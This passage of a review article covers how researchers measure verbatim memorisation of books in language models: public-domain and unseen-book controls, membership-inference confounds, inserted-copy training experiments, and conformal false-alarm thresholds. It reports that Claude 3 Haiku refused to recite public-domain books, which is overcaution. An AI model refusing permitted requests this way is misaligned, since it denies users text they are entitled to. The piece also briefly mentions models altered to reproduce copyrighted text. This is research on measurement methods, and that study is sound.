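| Mistral 7B | 1% | 0% | 1% | 2.8 words | 3.5 words |

Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral 7B copied almost nothing from either the copyrighted or the public-domain books. Any two English texts are likely to share a run of two or three words, so the models' scores are about what chance would produce. Mistral 7B almost never refused, so it had probably not memorised the books. Claude 3 Haiku refused equally often whether or not a book was in copyright. When asked directly for the first 100 words, it refused for every public-domain book. *SHIELD* calls the model overprotective.

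GPT-4o's refusals matched the books' copyright status most closely. When asked directly, it refused for 98% of the copyrighted books and for no more than 4% of the public-domain ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused only for public-domain books. Some of its refusals may have come from the provider's filter blocking recited text, since *SHIELD* counts blocked answers as refusals.

These figures also go out of date quickly. In *SHIELD*, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 3% of direct requests for public-domain books, whereas a few months earlier it had refused 91% of Mueller and colleagues' requests. OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime. The requests also differed, since *SHIELD* asked for 100 words and Mueller and colleagues asked for as much text as possible.

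A public-domain group can also reveal side effects of a new safeguard. *SHIELD* proposes a filter that recognises copyrighted text, looks up its legal status and instructs the model to refuse if necessary. Results for public-domain books did not change with the filter on. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers had filled the filter's database with copyrighted works, so a request for *Jane Eyre* was unlikely to trigger it. A harder test would include public-domain books in the database and check whether the filter allows them after looking up their status.

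### Books that are free in only some countries

The 20 books of mixed status in *SHIELD* have no single correct answer. Four of them show how much depends on the country:

| Book | Published | Author's death | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Of Human Bondage* | 1915 | 1965 | Free | In copyright until the end of 2035 |
| *The Rainbow* | 1915 | 1930 | Free | Free |
| *Gone with the Wind* | 1936 | 1949 | In copyright until the end of 2031 | Free |
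| *The Grapes of Wrath* | 1939 | 1968 | In copyright until the end of 2034 | In copyright until the end of 2038 |

*The Grapes of Wrath* belongs in the mixed group because some countries protect books for only 50 years after the author's death. *The Rainbow* is harder to justify, since it is out of copyright in both of the jurisdictions shown. *Mrs. Dalloway*, also in the group, was out of copyright in both by the time *SHIELD* appeared. *SHIELD* says US books from 1924 onward may still be in copyright, which was correct in 2019, but the cutoff had moved to 1929 by 2024. Single books can also be exceptions, such as *Peter Pan*, in which UK law gives a London children's hospital rights with no end date.

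*SHIELD* leaves open whether a model should supply these books, but suggests that providers could adapt answers to the user's location, as Netflix does with its films. Its own filter ignores location and treats any title on Project Gutenberg as out of copyright. Gutenberg follows US law, so a user in Germany could receive text from *Of Human Bondage* that is still in copyright there.

When asked directly, GPT-4o refused for 80% of the mixed books. The refusals may reflect caution about doubtful cases, or GPT-4o may have treated twentieth-century novels as copyrighted. Comparing *Of Human Bondage* and *The Rainbow*, both published in 1915, could help to separate these explanations. A safeguard based on EU law would block the first and allow the second, while one based on age would treat them alike.

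The choice of country also determines which books count as controls. EchoTrace lists George Orwell's *Animal Farm* as copyrighted, which is correct for the United States until the end of 2040. Under the rule Mueller and colleagues used, it would be in the public domain, because Orwell died in 1950. Moving a heavily memorised book like this one from one group to the other could noticeably change the averages in a benchmark with 15 or 20 books per group.

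### Results that others can check

Researchers can print public-domain text in full, so readers can judge the matches themselves. Ahmed and colleagues published comparisons of the real texts of *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* with the versions they obtained from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* prints the near matches from *The Great Gatsby* mentioned earlier. Duarte and colleagues plan to release their public-domain books, already cut into passages, with the models' outputs, but they will not release any copyrighted passages they recovered.

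Publishing test items usually damages a benchmark, because developers may train later models on them. This matters less for a positive control, which is supposed to be in the training data. But other teams can repeat only the public-domain part of the work from published files. They need their own copies of the copyrighted books, and an error that affects only those texts, such as a bad scan, could go unnoticed.

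A copyrighted novel can contain public-domain text. Agatha Christie's *And Then There Were None* repeats an old minstrel song several times. Mueller and colleagues regarded the song as public domain, so they did not count a model's recitations of it as possible infringements, however long they were.

### Why they cannot measure false alarms

If a test detects *Pride and Prejudice* in a model that has memorised it, the test is right. This result is useful, but it doesn't show how often the test would wrongly detect a book the model has never seen. A faulty test that classed all English prose as memorised would get a perfect score on memorised public-domain classics.

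Suppose two teams test the same model on 20 public-domain and 20 copyrighted novels. The first team requires long exact matches and finds memorised text in all 20 public-domain novels and six of the copyrighted ones. The second accepts any five matching words and finds memorised text in all 40. Both tests detect memorisation in the public-domain novels, which are the positive control, so those novels cannot show which team is right about the other 14 copyrighted ones. To find out, the teams need a negative control, for which Cooper recommends books published after the model's training.

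An obscure public-domain book is not a safe substitute, because it may have been online for decades and few developers publish enough about their training data to rule out its inclusion. Duarte and colleagues warn that a weak result does not prove a book was absent from the training data.

Researchers who train their own models have more options for controls. For some short texts, such as headlines, *Hubble* used two versions with the same meaning but different wording, and inserted one, chosen at random, into the training data. The omitted version can show how readily the model produces a particular wording it was not trained on.

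## Are public-domain books comparable with copyrighted ones?

Comparing public-domain with copyrighted books shows the effect of copyright only if the two groups are alike in everything else that affects a model's score, and they rarely are. Most benchmark books in the US public domain are at least 95 years old, and their age affects how many copies are online, how their authors wrote and why people still read them.

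### What differs besides legal status

The number of copies probably matters most. Many websites legally host *Moby-Dick*, whereas the full text of a recent novel is online mainly in pirated copies. Anthologies, study guides and student essays have also quoted old classics for a century or more. Some modern novels, such as the first *Harry Potter*, also appear widely online, but they are exceptions.

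Fewer than 1% of Victorian novels are still in print in classics series, and most public-domain controls come from this group. Recent bestsellers haven't gone through the same selection, and many will be forgotten by the time their copyright expires. The genres also differ, since thrillers and romances are more common among modern bestsellers than among classics.

Older books also differ in language, with spellings such as "mediæval", more uses of "upon" and fewer contractions. These differences can change a model's score even when memorisation plays no part. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, a small model, OLMo 2 1B, gave the tokens in ordinary sentences from old novels a typical probability of about 1.5%. For plain modern sentences written for the study, the figure was about 2.8%. The model predicted the modern sentences better even though only the novels were in its training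 data.

Familiarity with a period's prose will not get a model past the 0.1% threshold for a 50-token target, but style is a much bigger problem for tests that compare small differences in probability. Extra copies of a book affect both kinds of test.

### How extra copies lower the ratio

Suppose a model has no safeguards, and the share of a book it reproduces depends only on how many copies of the book are in its training data. A benchmark has 20 copyrighted and 20 public-domain books, all the same length.

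| Copies in the training data | Share of text reproduced | Copyrighted books | Public-domain books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 12 | 2 |
| 100 | 10% | 6 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 2 | 10 |

The average share reproduced in each group is:

Copyrighted: (12 × 1% + 6 × 10% + 2 × 50%) / 20 = 8.6%

Public domain: (2 × 1% + 8 × 10% + 10 × 50%) / 20 = 29.1%

The ratio of copyrighted to public-domain text is 8.6 / 29.1, or about 0.30, although the model treats every book alike. Mueller and colleagues measured a higher ratio, 0.367, for Llama 2, so exposure alone could explain that result. GPT-4's ratio of 0.023 is harder to explain by exposure, because with these invented numbers it would require a benchmark in which nearly every copyrighted book had ten copies and nearly every public-domain book had 1,000. GPT-4's refusals are still better evidence of a safeguard than its ratio.

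Comparing books with the same number of copies removes the effect. In each row of the table, the model reproduces the same share of both groups, so the ratio is 1. A ratio well below 1 in every row would suggest that something other than the number of copies contributed to the difference.

### Tests that detected the date

Researchers have made a similar mistake in membership inference, the task of inferring from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a test scores a random text from the training data (a member) higher than a random text from outside it (a non-member). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

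BookMIA, a 2023 test set, consists of 512-token excerpts from books. The members come from books in Books3 that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had been found to have memorised. The non-members come from books first published in 2023 or later. The best result on GPT-3 was an AUC of 0.88, which seemed to show that the test could recognise training data.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) then sorted such excerpts without using a language model. They trained a simple classifier, based only on which words an excerpt contains, on 80% of the excerpts and tested it on the rest. Its AUC was 0.91. The classifier might have learned the names of characters who appear in several books by the same author, so they also tested it with each author's books kept entirely in either the training part or the test part. The AUC was still 0.80.

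*SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 0.94 for a similar classifier. The most useful words included "upon" and parts of contractions such as "didn't" and "wasn't". The classifier could tell old books from new ones by their wording, so a high score on BookMIA may mean only that a membership test does the same.

Meeus and three of the same colleagues had tried to avoid this problem in 2023. They compared two groups of Gutenberg books, all originally published between 1850 and 1910. The members were books that Gutenberg had added by February 2019 and that were in the training data of OpenLLaMA, an open model. The non-members were books Gutenberg added later. Their test reached an AUC of 0.86 and identified 18.8% of the members while wrongly flagging 1% of the non-members.

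Das and colleagues rebuilt this test set and identified 55.1% of the members at the same false-alarm rate, using only the first 1,000 characters of each file. Gutenberg had changed its standard header in the meantime; for example, links that used to end in ".htm" now ended in ".html". Without the header, their method still identified 16.6% of the members from the text of the books.

Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of each book, which removed most of the standard text, but their word-based classifier still had an AUC of 0.89. Words that distinguished the two groups included "mediæval" and "colored". The books that Gutenberg added later had less old-fashioned formatting and fewer racial slurs. Matching the publication dates had not made the groups alike, even though both were old public-domain books.

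Texts split at random were much harder to tell apart. Meeus and colleagues applied their classifier to seven types of text from the Pile, an open training corpus whose creators had set aside a random part for testing. The AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55 for every type, about what guessing would give. They also tried published membership tests on Pythia 6.9B, a model trained on the Pile, using sets from the same random split. None did significantly better than chance, so their earlier success probably came largely from differences between the sets used then.

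WikiMIA, a test set of Wikipedia articles from before and after a cutoff date, had the same problem as BookMIA. Its later version, WikiMIA-24, changed only the date, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) notes that this version probably has the same weakness.

Benchmarks that use public-domain books as controls also compare old books with newer ones. Researchers should therefore check whether the age of the text could explain a difference in scores before attributing it to copyright.

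### Counting the copies

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, a study from September 2026, counted copies of texts in the training corpora of OLMo 2 and Pythia instead of guessing which texts the models were trained on. Its six Gutenberg books were *Dracula*, *Frankenstein*, *The Great Gatsby*, *Moby Dick*, *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. It also used twelve famous lines from a wider range of works, including *Hamlet*, the Gettysburg Address and the King James Bible.

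The counts are minimums because the search misses copies with different punctuation or line breaks. A broken search index would also return zero, so each batch began with a test search for the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice*, which are certainly in both corpora.

The study left out the beginning and end of each book because, in an earlier attempt with famous opening lines, the model's probabilities alone gave an AUC of 0.90. That left little room to measure whether any other method added information. Sentences from the middle of a book are also closer to the text a membership test would be used on in practice.

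Exposure varied widely even among these classics. A mid-book sentence from *Moby Dick* had about 100 copies in OLMo 2's corpus and ten in Pythia's, while one from *Sherlock Holmes* had about five in OLMo 2's and 14 in Pythia's. Across 747 sentences, the rank correlation between counts in the two corpora was 0.15. A public-domain book can therefore be a strong positive control for one model and a weak one for another.

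The study created most non-members by changing one word of a real sentence to a near-synonym, such as "house" to "cottage", and checked that the altered sentences did not appear in the corpus. The next table shows how well OLMo 2 1B's probabilities separated the real sentences from the non-members.

| Real sentences | Copies in OLMo 2's corpus | Non-members | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of novels | 1–9 | Mostly one-word edits | 0.66 |
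| Middle of novels | 10–99 | Mostly one-word edits | 0.59 |
| Middle of novels | 100–999 | Mostly one-word edits | 0.57 |
| Famous lines | 1,192 (median) | One-word edits | 0.83 |
| Famous lines | 1,192 (median) | New modern sentences | 0.94 |

If the test detected exposure, the AUC should rise with the number of copies. It instead falls slightly from one copy to 999, though the decline is within the margin of error. The famous lines score much higher, but their AUC also depends on the choice of non-members. In the last two rows, replacing the edits with modern sentences raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.94 with the same famous lines. The size of this increase is uncertain because there are only twelve lines.

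One-word edits are also flawed, because the author's word usually fits better than the replacement. For sentences from the middle of novels, the model gave the original a higher probability than the edit in more than 90% of pairs. On average, each token was about 1.5 times as probable in the original. The advantage was about the same whether the original had one copy or a hundred, so it mostly reflects good word choice rather than memorisation.

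The study's main experiment ran each sentence through an OLMo 2 model and a Pythia model of similar size, then checked whether the model that had seen more copies gave it a higher probability. Because this compares models on the same sentence rather than different sentences, the effects of author, spelling and length largely cancel out. Within each novel, the effect was in the expected direction but tiny. The correlation of about −0.08 mentioned earlier explains less than 1% of the variation.

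The study concludes that a model's probabilities are either weak or ambiguous evidence of membership. Exposure has almost no visible effect for ordinary sentences. The effect is strong for sentences with more than about 1,000 copies, but these are famous lines that are common in both corpora, so the effect of exposure can't be separated from the effect of whatever else makes a line famous.

This may not hold for larger models. The largest model in the study has 13 billion weights, and the results suggest that size matters. For the famous lines, the advantage of the original over the edit grew from about 1.7 times per token in the smallest OLMo 2 model to 2.5 times in the largest. The lines were the same for every model, so fame alone cannot explain the growth. The study also covers only short sentences, so it gives no reason to doubt that a model has memorised a novel when it reproduces whole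 pages word for word.

### Matching the books

One remedy is to choose public-domain books that resemble the copyrighted ones in popularity, length, genre and decade. Length and genre are fairly easy to match. Popularity is harder because the usual measures, such as Goodreads ratings, predict memorisation only loosely. For models with public training data, such as OLMo 2, researchers can count the copies of each book in the data and match books on that count.

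Matching books by decade is hardest under US law. For a copyrighted novel from 1955, the only public-domain matches from the same decade are books whose copyright nobody renewed, and most of those are forgotten. They would suit forgotten copyrighted novels but not *The Lord of the Rings*.

Comparable books are easier to find under EU law, where copyright depends on when the author died. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) is in the public domain in the EU, while Graham Greene's *The Heart of the Matter* (1948) stays in copyright until the end of 2061. But this pair can only test a safeguard that follows EU law.

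Books whose copyright has just expired offer another way to hold age constant. William Faulkner's *As I Lay Dying* (1930) entered the US public domain in January 2026, while his *Sanctuary* (1931) stays in copyright until the end of the year. Both were in copyright when developers collected data for models with a 2025 training cutoff. Neither yet had the free US copies that appear after copyright expires, so the difference in exposure should be smaller than between *Moby-Dick* and a recent bestseller. A safeguard that followed US law during 2026 would block *Sanctuary* and allow *As I Lay Dying*.

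None of the benchmarks described so far uses this design, and it has drawbacks. Few well-known novels come out of copyright each year. Free copies also spread after the expiry date, so the books become less comparable for newer models. If a model refuses to recite either novel, its developer may have trained it before the expiry date.

Researchers can check any method of matching the two groups of books by training a simple classifier to tell them apart from the text alone. Das and colleagues recommend comparing every membership test with a strong baseline of this kind. If the classifier succeeds, the groups still differ in wording, but a failure doesn't rule out differences that a better classifier would find.

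Researchers can also try to remove the differences after collecting the texts. *Nob-MIAs* (2024) tries this with 7,300 Gutenberg books from an older training collection and 2,400 that Gutenberg added later, all published between 1850 and 1910. But selecting texts afterwards can create new differences. Other researchers derived a test set from the Pile's random split and removed non-members that shared too many phrases with the training data. Meeus and colleagues found that, for scientific papers, the strictest version of this filter raised their classifier's AUC from about 0.50 to 0.73, because the remaining non-members were unusual.

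### Inserting known numbers of copies

Researchers who train a model themselves can randomly choose how many copies of each passage to include in the training data. Passages with many copies and passages with none then have the same mix of authors, spelling and genres. The drawback is the cost of training.

*Hubble* did this with models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights. The researchers took 1,000-character passages from two groups of Gutenberg books, popular ones with more than 5,000 downloads and unpopular ones with fewer than 100. The experiment ran as follows:

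1. They started from an English web corpus of 500 billion tokens, and used 100 billion of them for a smaller version.
2. They removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the passages or other texts they planned to insert, so that the counts would be accurate.
3. They randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.
4. They inserted the copies between ordinary documents throughout the corpus.
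5. For each model size and corpus size, they trained one model with the insertions and one without.

Popularity made little difference when the number of copies was fixed. The smaller models memorised passages from popular and unpopular books about equally, and the larger ones memorised the popular passages only slightly better. The researchers had expected a larger gap, because the rest of the corpus probably discusses popular books more. This supports the view that models memorise famous books mainly because they see more copies of the text, though the evidence comes from fairly small models and short passages.

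The number of copies, by contrast, had a very large effect. The next table shows how well membership tests separated inserted passages from passages with no copies. It covers unpopular books and the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens. The simplest test uses only the average probability of the tokens.

| Copies inserted | AUC, simplest test | AUC, best of four tests |
|---|---|---|
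| 1 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* seems to contradict this, since even hundreds of copies had no visible effect there, but its experiment was different. It tested OLMo 2 1B on sentences of 10 to 16 words, while the Hubble model in the table has about eight times as many weights and was tested on much longer passages. Hubble's non-members are also separate passages, whereas the other paper's are one-word edits, which share most of their text with a sentence the model has seen.

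Memorisation also depends on the size of the corpus. The same number of copies led to less memorisation in the Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. OLMo 2 1B was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, eight times as many as the larger Hubble corpus, so 512 copies in its training data are about as frequent as 64 in that Hubble corpus.

Memorisation also depended on when the copies appeared in training. When the researchers inserted the copies only in the first quarter, the finished 1-billion-weight model had not memorised them. It memorised more when the copies appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Two books with the same number of copies can therefore get different scores.

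Two measures of the same passage can also give different results. *Hubble* also inserted recent Wikipedia articles into the training data. In one of the larger models, four copies were enough to measurably raise the probabilities the model assigned to the text, but exact reproduction increased only at 16 copies. A benchmark that measures only exact reproduction would miss the effect of four copies.

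### Repeated passages in a larger model

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) repeated the idea on a much larger scale in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*. They trained Apertus, a pair of open Swiss models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. They inserted Gutenberg passages into the training data between 1 and 128 times each as a stand-in for copyrighted books, and kept other passages out as a baseline.

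Apertus was also trained with Goldfish loss, a method meant to prevent memorisation. It excludes about 2% of the tokens from the calculation that adjusts the weights, so the model never learns to predict those tokens from that copy. Whether a token is excluded depends on the 50 tokens before it, so the same tokens are excluded from every identical copy of a passage. A model reproducing the passage should therefore go wrong at one of them.

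The developers gave the models between 50 and 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens they generated with the original. The average ROUGE-L score was about 0.18 whether a passage had appeared 128 times or never. The models often repeated themselves when they always chose the most likely token, which could alone have kept the scores low. But the scores stayed the same when the 70-billion-weight model drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, which made its text almost as varied as the originals.

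This is good evidence that Apertus did not memorise most of the passages, but weaker evidence that Goldfish loss was the reason. The baseline is a set of passages that the developers did not insert, rather than a second model trained without Goldfish loss. The corpus is also 30 times the size of Hubble's larger one, so 128 copies in it are about as frequent as four in Hubble's, a level at which memorisation was weak. However, the larger Apertus model has almost nine times as many weights as the largest Hubble model, and larger models usually need fewer copies to memorise a text.

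Of the 10,672 passages, 22 scored 0.7 or higher. All 22 came from famous texts, including Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution, which appeared many times in the web data as well as in the inserted copies. The web copies had different line breaks, so Goldfish loss left out different tokens, and the model could learn from one copy what was missing from another. Hubble's developers reduced this problem by removing matching documents before training.

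Apertus also scored high on tables, recipe lists and contents pages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues attribute this to the repetitive format, which a model can continue without having memorised the page. If a benchmark compares cookery books with novels, this difference in genre could look like a difference in memorisation.

On timing, the Apertus results point in the opposite direction from Hubble's. Among the most strongly memorised passages, those inserted in the first 9 trillion tokens scored higher than those inserted in the next 3 trillion. But the two sets contained different passages, and the developers caution that one set may have been harder to memorise. Hubble's comparison is better controlled because it inserted the same texts at different times, though only in its small models.

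### Could inserted passages replace copyrighted books?

Inserted passages are better than copyrighted novels in almost every respect for studying how memorisation works. Researchers know the number of copies, and random assignment removes differences in age and style. They can also publish everything, and both Hubble and Apertus come with their inserted texts. The passages don't have to be old prose, and Hubble uses some from Wikipedia.

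But these experiments don't measure how much of *The Hobbit* a deployed model has memorised. To predict that from Hubble's results, a researcher would need to know how many copies of the novel were in the training data, how large the corpus was, when the copies appeared during training and how the developer trained the model. Most developers don't publish this information. Even with it, the prediction would be rough, because commercial models may be far larger than Hubble's and a novel is hundreds of times as long as the passages Hubble uses. An author who wants to know whether a particular model can reproduce a particular book still has to test the model on that book.

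Inserted passages are more useful for checking the tests themselves. If a test misses passages that appeared 16 times in a model's training data but detects those that appeared 64 times, researchers know roughly how many repetitions the test needs to give a positive result for that model. When they use the same test on copyrighted books in other models, they have a better idea of what a negative result means.

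## What do books published after training add as controls?

If a test finds memorised text in a novel published after the model's training ended, the finding is a false alarm. Running the test on enough of this unseen text shows how often it raises false alarms.

Cooper and colleagues give an extreme example in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, where the prompts contain the whole target. They asked a chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat Wikipedia passages word for word. It returned 70.1% of 3,000 training passages exactly, and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from after its training cutoff.

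Cooper and colleagues also examined a published test that counts a quotation as memorised if software can find a prompt, shorter than the quotation, that makes the model produce it. On Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take passed this test. So did a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals. Cooper and colleagues had to loosen the success rule slightly to get either result, and the prompt for Brunson's remark contained several words from the remark. Llama 2 may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but passing the test does not prove it, because a remark made after the model was trained also passed.

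### False alarms from short matches

How often a model reproduces unseen text depends heavily on the length of the target. Cooper and colleagues measured this on OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after its training cutoff. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and continued with the most likely token at each step.

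| Length of target | Training passages reproduced | False-alarm floor | Floor as a share of the training rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens (about 7 words) | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens (about 37 words) | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

The floor is very close to the share of unseen passages that the model reproduced. The model reproduced 91 of the 5,000 short ones, and the study adds one to both numbers, for reasons explained below, so the floor for short passages is 92 / 5,001, or 1.84%.

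The model reproduced 377 training passages (7.54%), but it would probably have got about a quarter of those right without having seen them. Seven words are often easy to guess in an encyclopedia, where thousands of biographies and town descriptions follow the same pattern. If the researchers had tested only the training passages, they would have attributed all 377 to memorisation. The comparison cannot show which of the 377 were guesses.

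With 50-token targets, the model reproduced only one unseen passage, which contained older text, so the true rate for unseen text is below 0.04%. With one-token targets, the model was right for 65% of training passages and 58% of unseen ones.

Cooper and colleagues include *Speak, Memory*, the name cloze study, among those that relied on short matches without such a comparison. Its baselines were the most common name and a person working from memory. Neither measures how many names a capable language model would guess correctly in a novel it had never seen.

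### How many controls a claim needs

A model either reproduces a passage or doesn't when it always picks the likeliest token, so there is no threshold to adjust. Scoring the probability of the target does require one, and Cooper and colleagues set it using unseen passages. They compare each passage they want to test with N controls and calculate a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (N + 1)

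If the model had never seen the tested passage, the passage's score should be comparable to the controls' scores and equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. A small p therefore means that an unseen passage would rarely rank so high.

Suppose a researcher has nine controls. If the tested passage scores higher than all of them, p = (1 + 0) / 10 = 10%. If one control scores at least as high, p = 20%. No result can bring p below 10%, even if the tested passage is a million times as probable as the best control, because an unseen passage would come first one time in ten by chance. With N controls, a researcher cannot certify a false-alarm rate below 1/(N + 1), so certifying 1% takes 99 controls and certifying 0.1% takes 999. EchoTrace has five unseen books, so a test that used whole books as units could not certify a rate below 1/6, or about 17%.

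With 5,000 controls and a chosen rate of 0.1%, a passage must score higher than the fifth-best control (5 / 5,001 is just under 0.1%). For 10-token targets, this meant the model had to give the text a probability above 95%. For 50-token targets, the threshold was about 0.0009%, roughly a hundredth of the 0.1% threshold in the 200-book study.

At these settings, the test detected memorisation in 2.64% of the training passages with long targets and 1.06% with short ones, after subtracting the false-alarm rate. It detected more with long targets even though the model reproduced far fewer of them exactly.

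The guarantee has several limits:

- It applies to one passage at a time. A researcher who tests 5,000 unseen passages at a rate of 0.1% should expect about five false alarms. With the simplest correction, keeping the chance of even one below 0.1% would take about five million controls.
- It is an average over all the sets of controls the researcher might have drawn. With 5,000 controls, the true rate would lie between about 0.03% and 0.2% for 95% of those sets.
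- It requires controls that resemble the tested passages in everything but membership. If the controls are harder to predict because of their age or style, the threshold will be too low and there will be more false alarms than promised.
- As with any failed extraction, the model may still have memorised a passage that misses the threshold.

### Old text in new sources

Text with a recent date can still include older material. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained text from before the cutoff, and ten of those were among the highest-scoring. At the strictest setting, where a passage must score higher than every control to count as memorised, removing these controls raised the measured share of memorised passages from 0.44% to 3.06%.

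This kind of error makes a test too cautious and can also lead to a wrong conclusion about extraction in general. *Language models may verbatim complete text they were not explicitly trained on* (2025) argues that models can reproduce text their developers excluded from the training data, which would make extraction poor evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues reply that the researchers left near-copies of that text in the training data. A model that completes a famous line of the US Constitution has probably seen it in another document, so the line is not a valid negative control.

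Cooper and colleagues also used the cleaned controls to compare three sizes of OLMo 2. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they found memorisation in 7.6% of training passages for the model with 7 billion weights, 9.1% for 13 billion and 11.4% for 32 billion. Larger models predict all text better, but they set a separate threshold for each model using the same unseen passages, so better prediction alone should not produce this increase.

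### Four authors with an old and a new book

A lawsuit over one novel concerns that book rather than a population of passages, so Cooper and colleagues used a different comparison for books. They paired four books from Books3 with later books by the same authors and ran the sliding window over all eight, using Llama 3.1. They date the model's cutoff to December 2023 and the 200-book study used July 2024, but the newer books came out after both dates. In two of the pairs, both books belong to the same series, so they share characters as well as an author.

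The threshold for each pair is the highest score of any 50-token target in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten. Before setting it, the researchers removed old quotations from the newer book, because a single well-known one could push the threshold close to 1, and then almost nothing in the older book would count as memorised. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* (2025), for example, repeats lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and quotes *The Hunger Games*. To find such quotations, the researchers examined the highest-scoring targets and used Claude to search the web for earlier sources. A person checked every passage before they removed it.

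The results below are for Llama 3.1 70B. The last column counts only text that scored at least 100,000 times the threshold.

| Book in the training data | Later book by the same author | Threshold | Coverage | Coverage with the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Brown, *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| Suzanne Collins, *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
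| Ta-Nehisi Coates, *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| Joseph Finder, *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | Almost none |

These thresholds are so low because they apply to the product of 50 token probabilities. A value of 10⁻²¹ corresponds to an average of about 38% per token, and no target in Dan Brown's own new prose scored higher than that. The old threshold of 0.1% required about 87% per token. Using that threshold, the 200-book study found 14% coverage of *The Hunger Games* and 14.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, so it missed more than half of what the new method counts as memorised in each.

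The book thresholds have no certified false-alarm rate. Neighbouring targets share most of their text, so thousands of targets from one novel are not thousands of independent controls. Suppose the model had seen neither of an author's two books, and both were equally long and equally predictable. The highest-scoring target would be as likely to fall in the older book as in the newer one, so up to half the time something in the older book would clear the threshold by chance.

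One or two targets above the line therefore mean very little. *Killer Instinct* had exactly one, and its other scores looked like those of the unseen novel. But in each of the other three books, at least a quarter of the targets scored 100,000 times higher than anything in the book's partner. *Killer Instinct* was also in Books3, so its result shows that a book can be in the training data without this test detecting it.

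The researchers cleaned only the newer books. Quotations and publishers' pages in the older ones still count towards coverage, and the model may have learned that text from other sources. The thresholds also can't be reused for other models. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the same method gave a threshold of 10⁻³⁶ for Coates instead of 10⁻²⁴.

### Memorised text that nobody could extract

A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ can be evidence of memorisation, but users will almost certainly never see it. A 95% chance of generating it at least once would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

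Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorised" only if its score clears a threshold based on unseen text and a user could obtain it within a realistic number of attempts, for example 100,000. By that definition, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, or 18.7% if near matches count.

A search method that takes about as much computation as 20 random attempts recovered near matches covering 2.3% of the book that 100,000 random attempts would probably have missed. The share of a book that can be extracted therefore depends on the method as well as the amount of computation.

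In court, someone arguing that the model contains a copy of the novel would cite the 68.5% figure, while someone arguing that users are unlikely to obtain much of it would cite the 12.3% figure.

### Authors who will never publish again

The Sherlock Holmes stories cannot be matched with an unseen new book by the same author, because Arthur Conan Doyle died in 1930. The same limit applies to the books of Jane Austen, Herman Melville and nearly every other author in the public-domain half of a benchmark.

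In such cases, Cooper and colleagues suggest using a looser comparison, such as recent mysteries by other writers or a wide range of new English prose, and stating clearly that it is looser. They did something similar with their own four pairs, applying the highest of the four thresholds, 10⁻²¹, to every book, which can only lower the coverage. A looser comparison doesn't fully solve the problem for Conan Doyle, because new prose differs from his in age and style.

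A closer match might be a novel from the 1890s that no library has scanned. Someone would have to type it out, as was done for the chapters in the Common Library, and check that no extracts were online. None of the studies described so far has done this.

Even for living authors, a book stops working as a negative control for models whose training data was collected after it came out. *Sunrise on the Reaping* works for Llama 3.1 but not for a model whose developer collected its training data in 2026. Authors who have published a well-known book and then another in the past year or so are also few and fairly successful, so same-author pairs can't easily cover obscure writers.

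### The dispute over five-word matches

The most prominent disagreement about negative controls concerns the five-word matches behind the claim, mentioned earlier, that models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested 81 books by 47 authors, prompting the three altered models with a detailed summary of each passage. Coverage, pooled over 100 outputs per passage, averaged 35.2% for the 30 books in one experiment and 48.5% for the 51 in another, compared with 7.4% for the unaltered GPT-4o.

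Cooper published a critique, partly about the short matches, after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using the paper in lawsuits. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reports coverage of 20–51%, although no output contained more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was supposed to match. Some five-word matches contain fewer than five ordinary words, because the software splits a contraction such as "don't" into two words.

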